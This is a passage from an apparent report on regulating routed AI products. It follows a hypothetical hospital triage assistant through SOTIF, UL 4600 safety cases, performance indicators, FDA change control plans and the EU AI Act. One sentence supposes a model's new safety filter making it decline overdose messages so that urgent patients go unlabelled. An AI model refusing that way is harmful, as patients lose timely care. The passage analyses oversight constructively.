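The hospital can interrupt this chain of events at any step. It could send all very short messages to A, or have a nurse look at every "routine" message within an hour, which would reduce the harm without changing the router.

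The typical triggering condition for a router is a query that looks easy but is hard, such as the reply "a bit, on the stairs", which makes sense only with the earlier turns. Some triggering conditions have nothing to do with the query. An outage of A is one, because the hospital's fallback then sends every message to B.

SOTIF also covers foreseeable misuse. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* gives the example of someone who suddenly turns the steering wheel while the car is driving itself. At the hospital, patients might learn that the word "chest" gets a quick reply and add it to their prescription requests. The nurses would have more messages to read, so the urgent ones would wait longer.

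### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: requests to move an appointment, which B sorts correctly | Area 2: short, vague messages, which B often gets wrong in tests |
| Unknown | Area 4: untested messages that the assistant would sort correctly | Area 3: untested messages that it would get wrong |

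Developers must reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level. They can change the design to address area 2 because they know which hazards it contains. Area 3 is harder because its hazards are unknown. Developers search for them by testing, and each hazard they find moves to area 2.

The hospital can estimate how much of its traffic is still unknown. Suppose clinicians sort 3,000 randomly chosen messages into kinds, and 60 kinds occur only once. Under the Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical estimate, the chance that the next message is of a kind they haven't seen is about 60 / 3,000 = 2%. This figure covers areas 3 and 4 together, so most of the 2% may be harmless. It also depends on how finely the clinicians divide messages into kinds.

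Changes to the product can move scenarios back into the unknown areas. Tuesday's change to the threshold affected only the 5% of messages that moved from A to B, which brought B's share of the traffic to 15%. When the supplier replaces B on Wednesday, all 15% become unknown again. Patients go on writing the same messages, but nobody knows how the new B will sort them. It may now handle vague messages correctly, or it may get appointment requests wrong. Selection doesn't make any scenario unknown, as long as the tests covered the route that the router picks.

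### Acceptance criteria and monitoring

Developers could search for unknown hazards forever, so SOTIF has them set acceptance criteria, which state how much risk they will accept. In ISO's 2021 draft of the standard, the clause on acceptance criteria comes before the one on finding insufficiencies. This order makes sense because a developer who has already seen the test results may be tempted to pick a criterion the product meets.

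For example, the hospital might accept the assistant marking an urgent message as routine in fewer than 1% of conversations. It then needs a validation target, which is the amount of testing required to show that the assistant meets this limit. If clinicians check 2,000 random conversations and find no more than 12 such failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a random sample of that size will contain few examples of anything rare, so the hospital still has to look for triggering conditions deliberately.

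ISO says that maintaining SOTIF requires activities during operation. After release, the hospital would collect messages that the assistant sorted wrongly, work out what triggered each failure, and check whether other messages could trigger it too.

### What UL 4600 requires

SOTIF produces many analyses and test results. UL 4600, a voluntary standard, requires the manufacturer of a self-driving vehicle or similar product to connect its evidence in a safety case. UL developed the standard with the safety researcher Philip Koopman and published it as *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). The current edition is UL (2023).

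A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Koopman (2021) illustrates this with the claim that a car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the car detects them and steers around them, or stops if it can't. Each part of that argument becomes a smaller claim, with tests, analysis or simulations as evidence.

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address but lets the manufacturer choose most of the evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the draft UL put to a vote required false negative and false positive rates to support the claim that a car perceives its surroundings well enough. Manufacturers could add other metrics. They can skip items that don't matter for their product. Koopman told Mobility Engineering Tech that the aim is to make sure they don't miss something that matters.

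UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, which means someone other than the people who wrote the safety case has to check it. Perforce's *What Is UL 4600?* lists independent assessment among its topics.

UL states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the case also decides what counts as safe. The definition concerns the risk of the whole product, so a case could succeed even if one small group of users faced a much higher risk than everyone else.

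Finally, UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman's blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a metric with a threshold that is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Collisions are a lagging metric, while pedestrians missed by a single sensor are a leading one, because such misses can happen without a collision. Ride smoothness matters to passengers, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

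### A safety case for the triage assistant

A short safety case for the hospital could use Monday's router and pool, with the fixed rule that messages mentioning the chest, breathing or an overdose never count as routine. Only model A ever asks the patient a question, and it may ask only one. A conversation can therefore stay with model A, stay with model B, or start with A and finish with B.

The top claim is that, at this hospital, the assistant marks an urgent message as routine in fewer than 1% of conversations. Six smaller claims support it:

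| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | A fails in at most 0.4% of the conversations it handles alone | 12 failures in 5,000 tests (upper limit 0.39%) |
| Route B | B fails in at most 5% of the conversations it handles alone | 36 failures in 1,000 tests (upper limit 4.7%) |
| Handovers | At most 5% of conversations fail when A asks a question and B sorts the reply | 12 failures in 400 tests with simulated patients (upper limit 4.8%) |
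| Router | At most 12% of conversations finish with B | 1,100 of 10,000 in a month's trial (upper limit 11.5%) |
| Fallback | When A is down, nurses sort every message | Monthly drills in which the hospital turns A off |
| Fixed rule | The assistant never marks a message as routine if it contains one of the listed terms | Code review, and a test of every term |

The numbers are invented, but they match the assistant's earlier failure rates if the rule catches 70% of failures on each route. The upper limits are at 95% confidence. The argument that connects them is the weighted sum. At most 12% of conversations finish with B and fail up to 5% of the time, and the others fail up to 0.4% of the time, so the failure rate is at most

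0.88 × 0.4% + 0.12 × 5% ≈ 0.95%

Each of the four measured claims has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so this argument guarantees only 80% confidence that all four are true. A stratified estimate supports the top claim better, giving a failure rate of 0.60% with an upper limit of about 0.75%.

Writing the case exposes a fault in the original design, which sent every message to B when A was down. B fails on 4% of all messages, or about 1.2% with the fixed rule, so the top claim would have been false during every outage. The hospital has to send messages to nurses instead when A is down.

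One SPI is B's monthly share of finished conversations, with a threshold of 12%. On Tuesday the supplier raised the router's threshold to 0.7, which increases B's share to about 16%. This breaches the SPI and defeats the router claim. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 1.14%, which no longer supports the top claim.

The top claim may still be true. If the rule also catches 70% of failures among the messages that moved, the actual failure rate rises only from 0.60% to about 0.66%. A breach therefore means that the hospital's argument needs repair, and a few hundred tests on those messages might be enough.

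The hospital also has to decide whether 1% is a sensible limit. With 10,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.6% means the assistant marks about 60 urgent messages as routine every month. A regulator could easily reject that, however good the argument is.

### Which claims survive a pool change

Suppose that the hospital refuses Tuesday's new threshold but lets the supplier replace B on Wednesday:

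| Claim | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | Survives | A still answers the same messages |
| Route B | Loses its evidence | The tests describe the old B |
| Handovers | Loses its evidence | The new B sorts the replies |
| Router | Survives, if the new B asks no questions | Only the router, A and the patients determine which conversations finish with B |
| Fallback | Survives | Nurses still take over |
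| Fixed rule | Survives | The rule works the same way for any model |
| Top claim | Unsupported until the hospital repeats two sets of tests | It depends on the route B and handover claims |

The hospital has to repeat 1,400 of its 6,400 tests. If the supplier replaced A instead, the hospital would have to repeat 5,400 tests and the trial of the router, because a new A might generate different questions and get different replies.

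A pool change can also make the case incomplete. If the new B does ask questions, some conversations will go from B to A, and the case has no claim about those. The hospital would have to add one and test it.

The claims about A and the router remain valid only if the supplier does not change the router. Microsoft's router recalibrates itself, so replacing B in a product built on it would put these claims in doubt too.

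All this assumes the hospital knows about the change. A second SPI could count answers from any model version not named in the safety case, with a threshold of zero. If the supplier reports the version with each answer, this SPI would reveal a new model within minutes, long before anyone had enough data to measure its failure rate.

### The risk of confirmation bias

People who write a safety case are trying to show that their product is safe, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this objection for years. The best-known example is a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft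 with such a long record was safe anyway.

A supplier whose router has run for a year without complaints could make the same mistake, especially if few patients learn that the assistant sorted their message wrongly.

The usual reply is to have people argue against the safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) applies this to UL 4600 by writing out the argument for relying on SPIs and looking for defeaters in it. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using language models to find defeaters. One defeater for the hospital's case is that the clinicians who labelled the tests may have missed some urgent messages, which would make every failure rate in the table too low. The hospital could check for this by seeing whether patients whose messages were marked "routine" went to the emergency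 department within a week.

Independent assessment is the other reply, but an assessor who only checks that each claim has some evidence could have approved the Nimrod's safety case. Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. For a router, an assessor could spend a fixed number of hours writing messages that look easy but aren't, and report how many the router misclassified. The assessor's pay shouldn't depend on the supplier getting its certificate.

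### Indicators and rare harms

SPIs can detect the worst harms too late, because those harms are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 leads to a death. At 10,000 conversations a month, the hospital would wait ten months on average for the first death. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, it would need about 300,000 conversations without a death, which would take 30 months. The supplier would probably have replaced the models several times by then.

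Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. RAND calculated that measuring a fatality rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. But Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replies that every software update may invalidate the earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly. A larger fleet therefore helps only if it can drive all the required miles between updates. Likewise, if a routed product's model pool changes often, more usage helps only if it provides enough data between changes.

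The main reply to this objection is that leading indicators let the hospital detect a problem without waiting for a death. Each month, the hospital could have clinicians sort 400 of B's conversations again without seeing B's labels. At B's current failure rate of 3.6%, they would find about 14 failures. An alarm set at 24 failures would go off by chance in about 1% of months. If B's failure rate doubled, the alarm would have about an 85% chance of going off in the first month.

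This works only for failures that the clinicians know how to look for. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* discusses whether a set of SPIs covers the whole safety case, and proposes "meta-SPIs" to check the indicators. For the hospital, a meta-SPI could be the number of serious incidents that no other indicator had detected beforehand. It would still be a lagging measure, but each incident would show the hospital where it needs a new indicator.

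Koopman accepts that nobody can prove a very low rate of harm before release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes an approach in which a company bases its decision to deploy on its engineering, as much validation as is feasible, a strong safety culture, and feedback from use. This is reasonable when the company can respond quickly to the feedback. However, it requires a good deal of trust in the company, and an outside certifier would find safety culture harder to verify than a failure rate.

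Another difficulty, which Koopman (2025) raises in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, is that a safety case covers a specific use in a specific environment. Someone has to be responsible when the product leaves that environment or people abuse it. The hospital can describe what its assistant is for, but the supplier of a general chatbot can't describe its use nearly as precisely. The supplier could still write a safety case for particular hazards, such as the chatbot helping someone make a weapon.

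### The UN regulation on automated driving

The law will soon require many carmakers to write safety cases. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations were not yet binding in early December.

The forum approved the same rules under two international agreements. A regulation under the 1958 agreement, which includes the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, binds the countries that apply it. The United Nations notified the agreement's parties of the draft on July 30 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around January 30, 2027 at the earliest. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 parties, so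 13 objections would stop the regulation. That seems unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous.

The United States, China and Canada voted for the version under a 1998 agreement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this version is a non-binding template that each country can choose whether to turn into national law.

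Under both versions, the manufacturer must present a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case and the manufacturer's procedures for managing safety. The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then monitor it in use and report serious events.

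The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the rules but criticised the January draft. It objected that nobody has defined how to measure a competent and careful driver. The draft also required manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without saying how many would be enough, and required an independent review without saying whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance added that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth.

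Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, only partly resolves the first objection. It would require manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver, but it doesn't recommend one method over another. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with evidence that is hard to compare.

The rules apply only to systems that can do all of the driving in the conditions they are designed for. They would not cover a motorway assistant that sets the car's speed while a human drives. If a robotaxi used a router to send unusual scenes to a larger remote model, the rules would require the manufacturer to show that the whole system, including the remote model, is safe.

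The Alliance also worried that extensive documentation could slow frequent updates. It asked for a way to adjust a system's permitted operating conditions without full recertification. A manufacturer that replaced its remote model every few weeks would need something similar, and its safety case would have to record which claims depend on that model.

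## How US medical device rules approve changes in advance

US medical device law already has what carmakers have asked for, a way to change a certified product without repeating the whole certification. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. A PCCP could probably cover a new threshold in the hospital's triage assistant, but probably not a model that nobody has named yet.

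### Why significant changes need a new submission

Most medium-risk devices that need FDA review go through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate (a device already legally on sale). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which takes more evidence. De Novo is a third route, for new kinds of low- or medium-risk device that have no predicate. On all three routes, the FDA reviews one design. Later changes generally require a follow-on submission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

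A manufacturer with a 510(k) has to file again if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The manufacturer decides for itself whether a change requires a new filing, and keeps a record of smaller changes that don't. In its clearance letter for UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, FDA (2025) warned that failing to file a required submission would make the device adulterated and misbranded, both of which are violations of federal law.

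The FDA received UpDoc's submission on September 29, 2025 and cleared it 85 days later. That wait is tolerable for a new product, but not for every update when the product's models change every few weeks. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019, and Congress added them to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C in December 2022. A change that would otherwise need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval needs neither if it is consistent with an authorised PCCP. According to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a transcript of the FDA's guidance by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency may require particular labelling, set performance requirements for the changes, and require notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

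The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It replaced a December 2024 version with the same title and recommends the same three-part plan for the same three routes to market. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, both versions have a decision flowchart and appendices with example scenarios. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the FDA's reviewers in some other way.

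### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make, in enough detail to test it. The manufacturer must state whether people will make the change or software will make it automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The manufacturer also states whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or whether the changes will differ between sites, for example because one hospital's patients are older.

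The guidance permits continuous learning in principle, so a PCCP could authorise a router to keep learning from its users by specifying a learning rule and limits on how far it may change the router. The plan would need a test that runs before each update takes effect, which is hard to automate if clinicians have to check the answers.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each listed change. The December 2024 guidance divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance. Test data must be separate from the data used for training and tuning, and should generally come from different sites.

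The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol's tests reduce the risks. FDA staff said in a January 2025 webinar on the guidance that the aim is reasonable assurance that the changed device will remain as safe and effective as the unchanged version.

Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its manufacturer retrained it under a PCCP that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of cases it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it rules out). It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients, and no patient could appear in both the training and the test data.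 So a manufacturer can replace a model under a PCCP, at least when it trains the new one itself by an agreed method.

### Two questions before each change

Before releasing a change, a manufacturer with an authorised PCCP asks two questions:

1. Does the description of modifications list this change?
2. Did the manufacturer follow the protocol's methods, and does the changed device meet the protocol's performance requirements?

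If both answers are yes, the manufacturer releases the change and documents it in its quality system. If either is no, the ordinary rules apply. FDA staff said in the webinar that this will usually mean a new submission, because a PCCP should contain only changes that would otherwise have needed one. Even a change that narrowly misses its acceptance criterion falls under the ordinary rules, as if the plan had never mentioned it.

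A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is tied to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to establish the plan again in the new submission. Revising the plan generally requires a submission too, but a shorter form, the Special 510(k), may be enough if well-established methods exist to evaluate the revision. The plan has its own title and version number, and Al-Faruque (2024), in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*, notes that the FDA added a section on this in December 2024. An auditor of a routed product would want the log to record the version numbers of both the device and the plan.

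A competitor that later uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the device as it stood before any changes under the PCCP. For example, a rival of the triage assistant would have to match the assistant at its original threshold of 0.5, even if the threshold has since changed. Without this rule, a small loss of accuracy that one plan allowed could become the baseline for the next device, which could lose a little more.

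Users also need to know that the device may change, so the FDA recommends that the labelling mention the PCCP. According to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the agency also recommends that the public summary of each authorisation describe the planned changes, test methods, performance requirements and how the manufacturer will inform users.

### What authorised plans cover

Few AI devices have a PCCP. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University School of Medicine. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP. For 72% of those 43, the researchers found a list of changes, a protocol, a notification plan and an impact assessment. For the rest, at least one of these was missing from the public record, though the FDA may have seen it in confidence.

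Dabek and colleagues call the low number a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to unidentified barriers. Part of the explanation may be that a PCCP is optional and requires the manufacturer to write test protocols for changes it may never make. A company that retrains its model only every two years may find it just as easy to file again each time.

UpDoc's plan is the most useful precedent for a router. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions six categories of change but lists only five: default values and clinical definitions, references to insulin products, new dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. The first category includes the default target range for blood glucose, the number of readings the app averages, and the largest insulin dose a clinician can set. The FDA has thus let a manufacturer plan changes to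 numerical settings in software that affects insulin doses.

The acceptance criteria require every automated test to pass, imported readings to match manually entered ones exactly, and the dosing logic to stay deterministic, always giving the same dose for the same inputs. A language model that sorts patients' messages couldn't meet requirements like these, so a plan for the triage assistant would need statistical criteria.

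A manufacturer can also add a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to a device already on sale, but only by filing with FDA. According to FDA's summary of its decision, Glytec submitted a new 510(k) for its insulin-management software, Glucommander, to update the cybersecurity controls and establish a PCCP.

### A sample plan for the triage assistant

The FDA has not ruled on a product like the hospital's assistant, so this is an analysis of how its rules would probably apply. Suppose the FDA has cleared the assistant as it was on Monday, with models A and B and a threshold of 0.5.

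When the router sends an easy message to B, the device is doing what the FDA cleared it to do, so choosing between the models isn't a modification and needs no PCCP. But the supplier would have had to validate the routing before clearance, with separate evidence for each route, for handovers between the models, and for the fallback when A is down.

A new threshold is a change to the design, and the supplier could plan for it with an entry like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

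| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The supplier may move the threshold from 0.5 to any value between 0.4 and 0.7. Both models, their prompts and the program that computes the scores stay at their cleared versions. |
| How and where | An employee makes each change by hand. Each hospital may have its own threshold. |
| Test data | 2,000 random messages from that hospital with scores between 0.5 and the new threshold, none of them used to train or tune the router |
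| Method | Both models sort every message. Clinicians who can't see the results decide which messages were urgent. |
| Main criterion | The rise in the failure rate over all messages is at most 0.05 percentage points, at 95% confidence. |
| Other criteria | False alarms on the test messages rise by at most 2 percentage points. Handovers from A to B pass the tests used for clearance. |
| Retraining | None |
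| Release | The supplier gives the router a new version number, tells the hospital a week ahead, and can restore the old threshold within an hour. |
| Impact | Risk: B, the weaker model, sorts more urgent messages. Benefit: B is faster, so patients wait less. |

A failure here is an urgent message marked as routine. To apply the main criterion, the supplier multiplies the share of messages rerouted to a different model by the upper limit on the difference between the two models' failure rates on those messages.

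Tuesday's change to 0.7 is on the list, but it would fail the performance requirement because it raises the overall failure rate by 0.2 percentage points, four times the margin. The supplier could keep the old threshold or file a new submission, in which it would have to defend a less accurate device.

This is stricter than the range method in ISO 26262, which would let the hospital approve every threshold up to 0.7 in advance. The FDA aims for the changed device to be as safe and effective as the unchanged one, and the supplier's savings don't count as a benefit to patients. A supplier could ask for a wider margin but would need a medical reason, such as much shorter waits.

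The same change might pass at a second hospital if most messages scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 there are questions about prescriptions, which B handles well. Suppose that, of 2,000 test messages, only B fails on 22 and only A fails on 20. B's failure rate is then 0.1 percentage points higher than A's, with an upper limit of about 0.63 on the difference. If messages in this score range make up 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate rises by at most 0.05 × 0.63 ≈ 0.03 points, and the supplier can release the change there. The plan therefore has to state whether changes are uniform or specific to a site.

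| Event | Listed? | Protocol met? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sends an easy message to B | Not a change | Not applicable | The original clearance covers it |
| Threshold rises to 0.7 at the first hospital | Yes | No | Ordinary rules; probably a new 510(k) |
| Threshold rises to 0.7 at the second hospital | Yes | Yes | Release and document |
| Threshold rises to 0.8 | No | Not applicable | Ordinary rules; probably a new 510(k) |
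| The supplier replaces B | No | Not applicable | Ordinary rules; almost certainly a new 510(k) |

The criterion compares each new threshold with the cleared one, not the most recent one. Otherwise the supplier could raise the threshold ten times, adding 0.05 percentage points to the failure rate each time, for a total increase of half a percentage point.

Changes can also interact, so the impact assessment has to consider them together. Suppose the plan had a second entry that let the supplier retrain B, and the retrained B failed 0.4 percentage points more often on all messages. At the cleared threshold, B receives 10% of traffic, so retraining alone adds 0.04 points. At the second hospital, the new threshold alone adds 0.03. Each change passes on its own, but together they add 0.09 points because the retrained B also answers the 5% of messages that moved, which adds another 0.02. The plan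 therefore also needs a limit on the combined rise.

### Whether a plan can cover a future model

An entry could allow any new model that passes the tests. The acceptance criteria could be the same no matter who trained the model, just as Fibresolve's retrained version had to meet the targets set for the original.

The answer depends on how much the tests can reveal. Fibresolve gives a narrow diagnostic result, so sensitivity and specificity cover most of what can go wrong. The triage assistant reads anything a patient types and may reply with a question. A new model could pass every planned test and still fail in a way nobody thought to test, for instance by taking patients' jokes about dying literally or by dismissing them too readily. The supplier also couldn't complete two of the protocol's four topics, data management and retraining, because another company will train the new model and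 hasn't announced how.

*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that, under the August 2025 guidance, a PCCP does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". A restricted replacement has a better chance of being accepted. The PCCP entry could name B's next version from the same developer, require a fixed release, and have the supplier repeat all 1,400 tests in the hospital's safety case that cover B's route and handovers. The FDA has not announced whether it would accept such an entry for a language model.

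### When another company changes the model

A device manufacturer that builds on another company's model may not control when that model changes. The manufacturer can ask for a fixed version, but developers withdraw old versions, sometimes with a month's notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 for some Codex users. A month would be much too short for a review as long as UpDoc's, so the manufacturer would have to take the device off the market or release a significant change without clearance.

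The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices it has authorised don't use it, according to MedTech Dive. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the maker of UpDoc announced that the app was the first cleared software device to use large language models that talk to patients.

The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc describes a "Conversation Service", which collects information from patients, and a separate "Clinical Service", but does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* concludes from the summary and a patent that the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol set up by the patient's clinician determines the dose.

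That design greatly reduces the risk from a new model but doesn't remove it. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 115 and the model records 150, the fixed protocol will compute the wrong dose even though it is working correctly. The app is also supposed to lock when a patient reports certain symptoms, and a model that overlooked one could prevent that. The changes listed in UpDoc's PCCP don't include replacing the language model, so the app's maker would have to assess a replacement under the ordinary rules. The FDA doesn't seem to have authorised any device that routes messages among several language models.

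The FDA has been asking for advice on these problems since 2024. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee first met that November to discuss generative AI devices, and the FDA's executive summary for the committee acknowledged open questions about how to regulate them. The committee met again in 2025 to discuss digital devices for mental health. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

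RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the paper's proposal that the agency evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed", not just the underlying model. This approach suits routed products well. For the hospital's assistant, it would mean testing A, B and the router together. The assistant would probably face demanding tests, because the paper rates advice on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain as high-risk. The paper would also count needless escalation as a failure, so a product couldn't pass by marking every message as urgent.

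According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper also recognises that a model's developer may make a change the device manufacturer didn't plan. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes how a third-party model can affect a device, including through its refusals and the format of its answers. In the triage assistant, if a new safety filter made B decline messages about overdoses, the most urgent patients might get no label.

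The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes and which ones it should review. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from documenting a change internally to getting authorisation before making it, with PCCPs as one mechanism. A manufacturer might also test the modified device against the benchmarks the original passed before going on sale. If the FDA adopted this approach and accepted those benchmarks as sufficient, a PCCP might cover a much wider range of future models than it probably can now.

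In October 2024, Innolitics, which advises device manufacturers, asked the FDA whether rerunning a device's tests every night would be enough to detect when a cloud company changes a model without notice. Nightly tests are worth running, but they can detect a change only after it has happened. At 10,000 messages a month, the new model could sort about 330 patient messages before the first test, and the stored test messages may not include the kinds it handles badly.

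A manufacturer can prevent others from changing a model unexpectedly by running one with downloadable weights on its own computers. The supplier of the triage assistant could do this for B and perhaps for A, if a good enough open model exists. It would then have to maintain the models itself and would get no improvements until it chose to file for them.

The FDA suggests a voluntary master file for models that only their developers can run. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that a developer would give the agency confidential information about a model, including its architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare and any commitment to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, so each manufacturer would still have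 to prove that its device is safe. A routed product might need a file for every model in its pool, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. The commitment to announce updates would probably help the most, since testing can reveal bad answers but not future changes.

The paper's most far-reaching question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and misses failures that appear only in use. This argument is especially strong for a routed product, because its pool of models may have changed by the time the study ends. But monitoring detects failures after they have reached patients, and it detects the rarest harms last.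 Innolitics also sells the kind of testing that manufacturers would need. The comment period closed on October 19. Patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### Practice in the UK and Canada

In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). The principles call for planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The paper also describes a similar exception for planned changes in EU law. Health Canada has since accepted PCCPs in licence applications for machine-learning devices, and the MHRA has planned to introduce them in a wider reform of UK device rules.

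The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, finished its own document in August 2026. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the document recommends essentially the same three parts and limits changes to those within the software's original intended use. Countries may still differ. For example, a revised plan generally needs authorisation again, but some regulators may allow minor revisions without it.

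A supplier that sells the triage assistant in several countries could therefore be allowed to change the threshold in one while still waiting for approval in another. It could delay the change until every regulator approved it, or run different thresholds in different countries. With different thresholds, test results from one country's version would be weaker evidence about the others.

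## Whether AI law regulates the model, the router or the product

Medical device regulators approve a whole product for a stated use, but AI laws vary more in what they regulate. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the systems that companies build from them, while California and New York regulate the most powerful models and the companies that train them. None of these laws has rules specifically for routers. In the EU, retuning a router can require a new assessment if the product has a high-risk use. Retuning the router in an ordinary chatbot usually creates no legal duty unless the router is also a safeguard.

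### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the thing people use, such as a chatbot or a triage assistant. According to *Recital 97*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers distinguish the two "to enable legal certainty". A model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

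A routed product is therefore one AI system with several models inside it. The router is part of the system, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it only picks a model. Under the Act, the supplier of the hospital's assistant is the system's provider, and the hospital is its deployer. The developers of models A and B have separate duties as model providers, such as documenting their models and giving information to the companies that build on them.

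The product's supplier needs those developers' help to comply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added AI models to the Act's list of components whose suppliers must sign a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs. A product whose pool contains models from five developers would need five agreements. The amended article doesn't specifically require advance notice of a model update, so the product's supplier should negotiate for it.

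The pool of models can also determine who supervises the product. The EU's AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, so it supervises ChatGPT and the Claude apps. National authorities supervise most others. The amended text doesn't address a pool that mixes a company's own models with those of other companies. On one reading, adding a single outside model could move supervision of a chatbot from the AI Office to a national authority, which lawmakers presumably didn't intend.

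### When the rules apply

The strictest rules for systems apply to high-risk uses. The Act's Annex III lists these uses, and one of them is emergency triage of patients, so the hospital's assistant is probably high-risk. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for both groups:

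| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
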